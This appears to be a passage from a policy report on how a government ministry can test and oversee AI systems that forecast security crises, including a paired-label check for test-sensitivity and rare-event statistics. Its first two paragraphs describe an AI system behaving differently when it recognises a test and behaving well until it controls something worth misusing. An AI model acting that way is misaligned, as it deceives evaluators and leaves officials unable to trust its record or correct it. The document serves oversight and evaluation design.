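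The system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this as one reason why testing only the finished model is inadequate. The ministry can easily check for it by submitting 200 cases twice, once labelled as an exercise and once as live. It doesn't need to know the outcomes, because if the label has no effect, the two sets of forecasts should differ no more than repeated runs with the same label do.

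A capable system might ignore the label and infer the stakes from the content. It might also behave well until it controlled something worth misusing, and its record from the earlier stages would not reveal this. Limiting a system's authority caps the loss it can cause but cannot rule out that it would behave this way. A ministry that considers this a real possibility should never let an AI system make a decision the ministry could not reverse, however good the system's record.

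### Events too rare to score

If a system handles *n* independent cases without a failure, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 3/*n* of such cases. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 cases without a failure. A ministry that faces one nuclear confrontation in a decade will never have that many.

The ministry can instead score forecasts of the common events that make up a rare one. Before a confrontation, a rival may recall an ambassador, move aircraft or cancel a meeting, and each happens often enough to forecast and score. Exercises can cover the rest. But a forecaster that predicts each event well may combine them poorly. The rating agencies could estimate how often single borrowers defaulted but badly underestimated how many would default together.

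For decisions of this kind, the AI system should remain an adviser, and officials should record their own answer before reading its answer. Human crisis teams have no record on such events either, which is a good reason to log and score the officials' judgments in the same way. Their lack of a record does not justify giving the decision to the AI system, since many governments may rely on the same model and make the same mistake.
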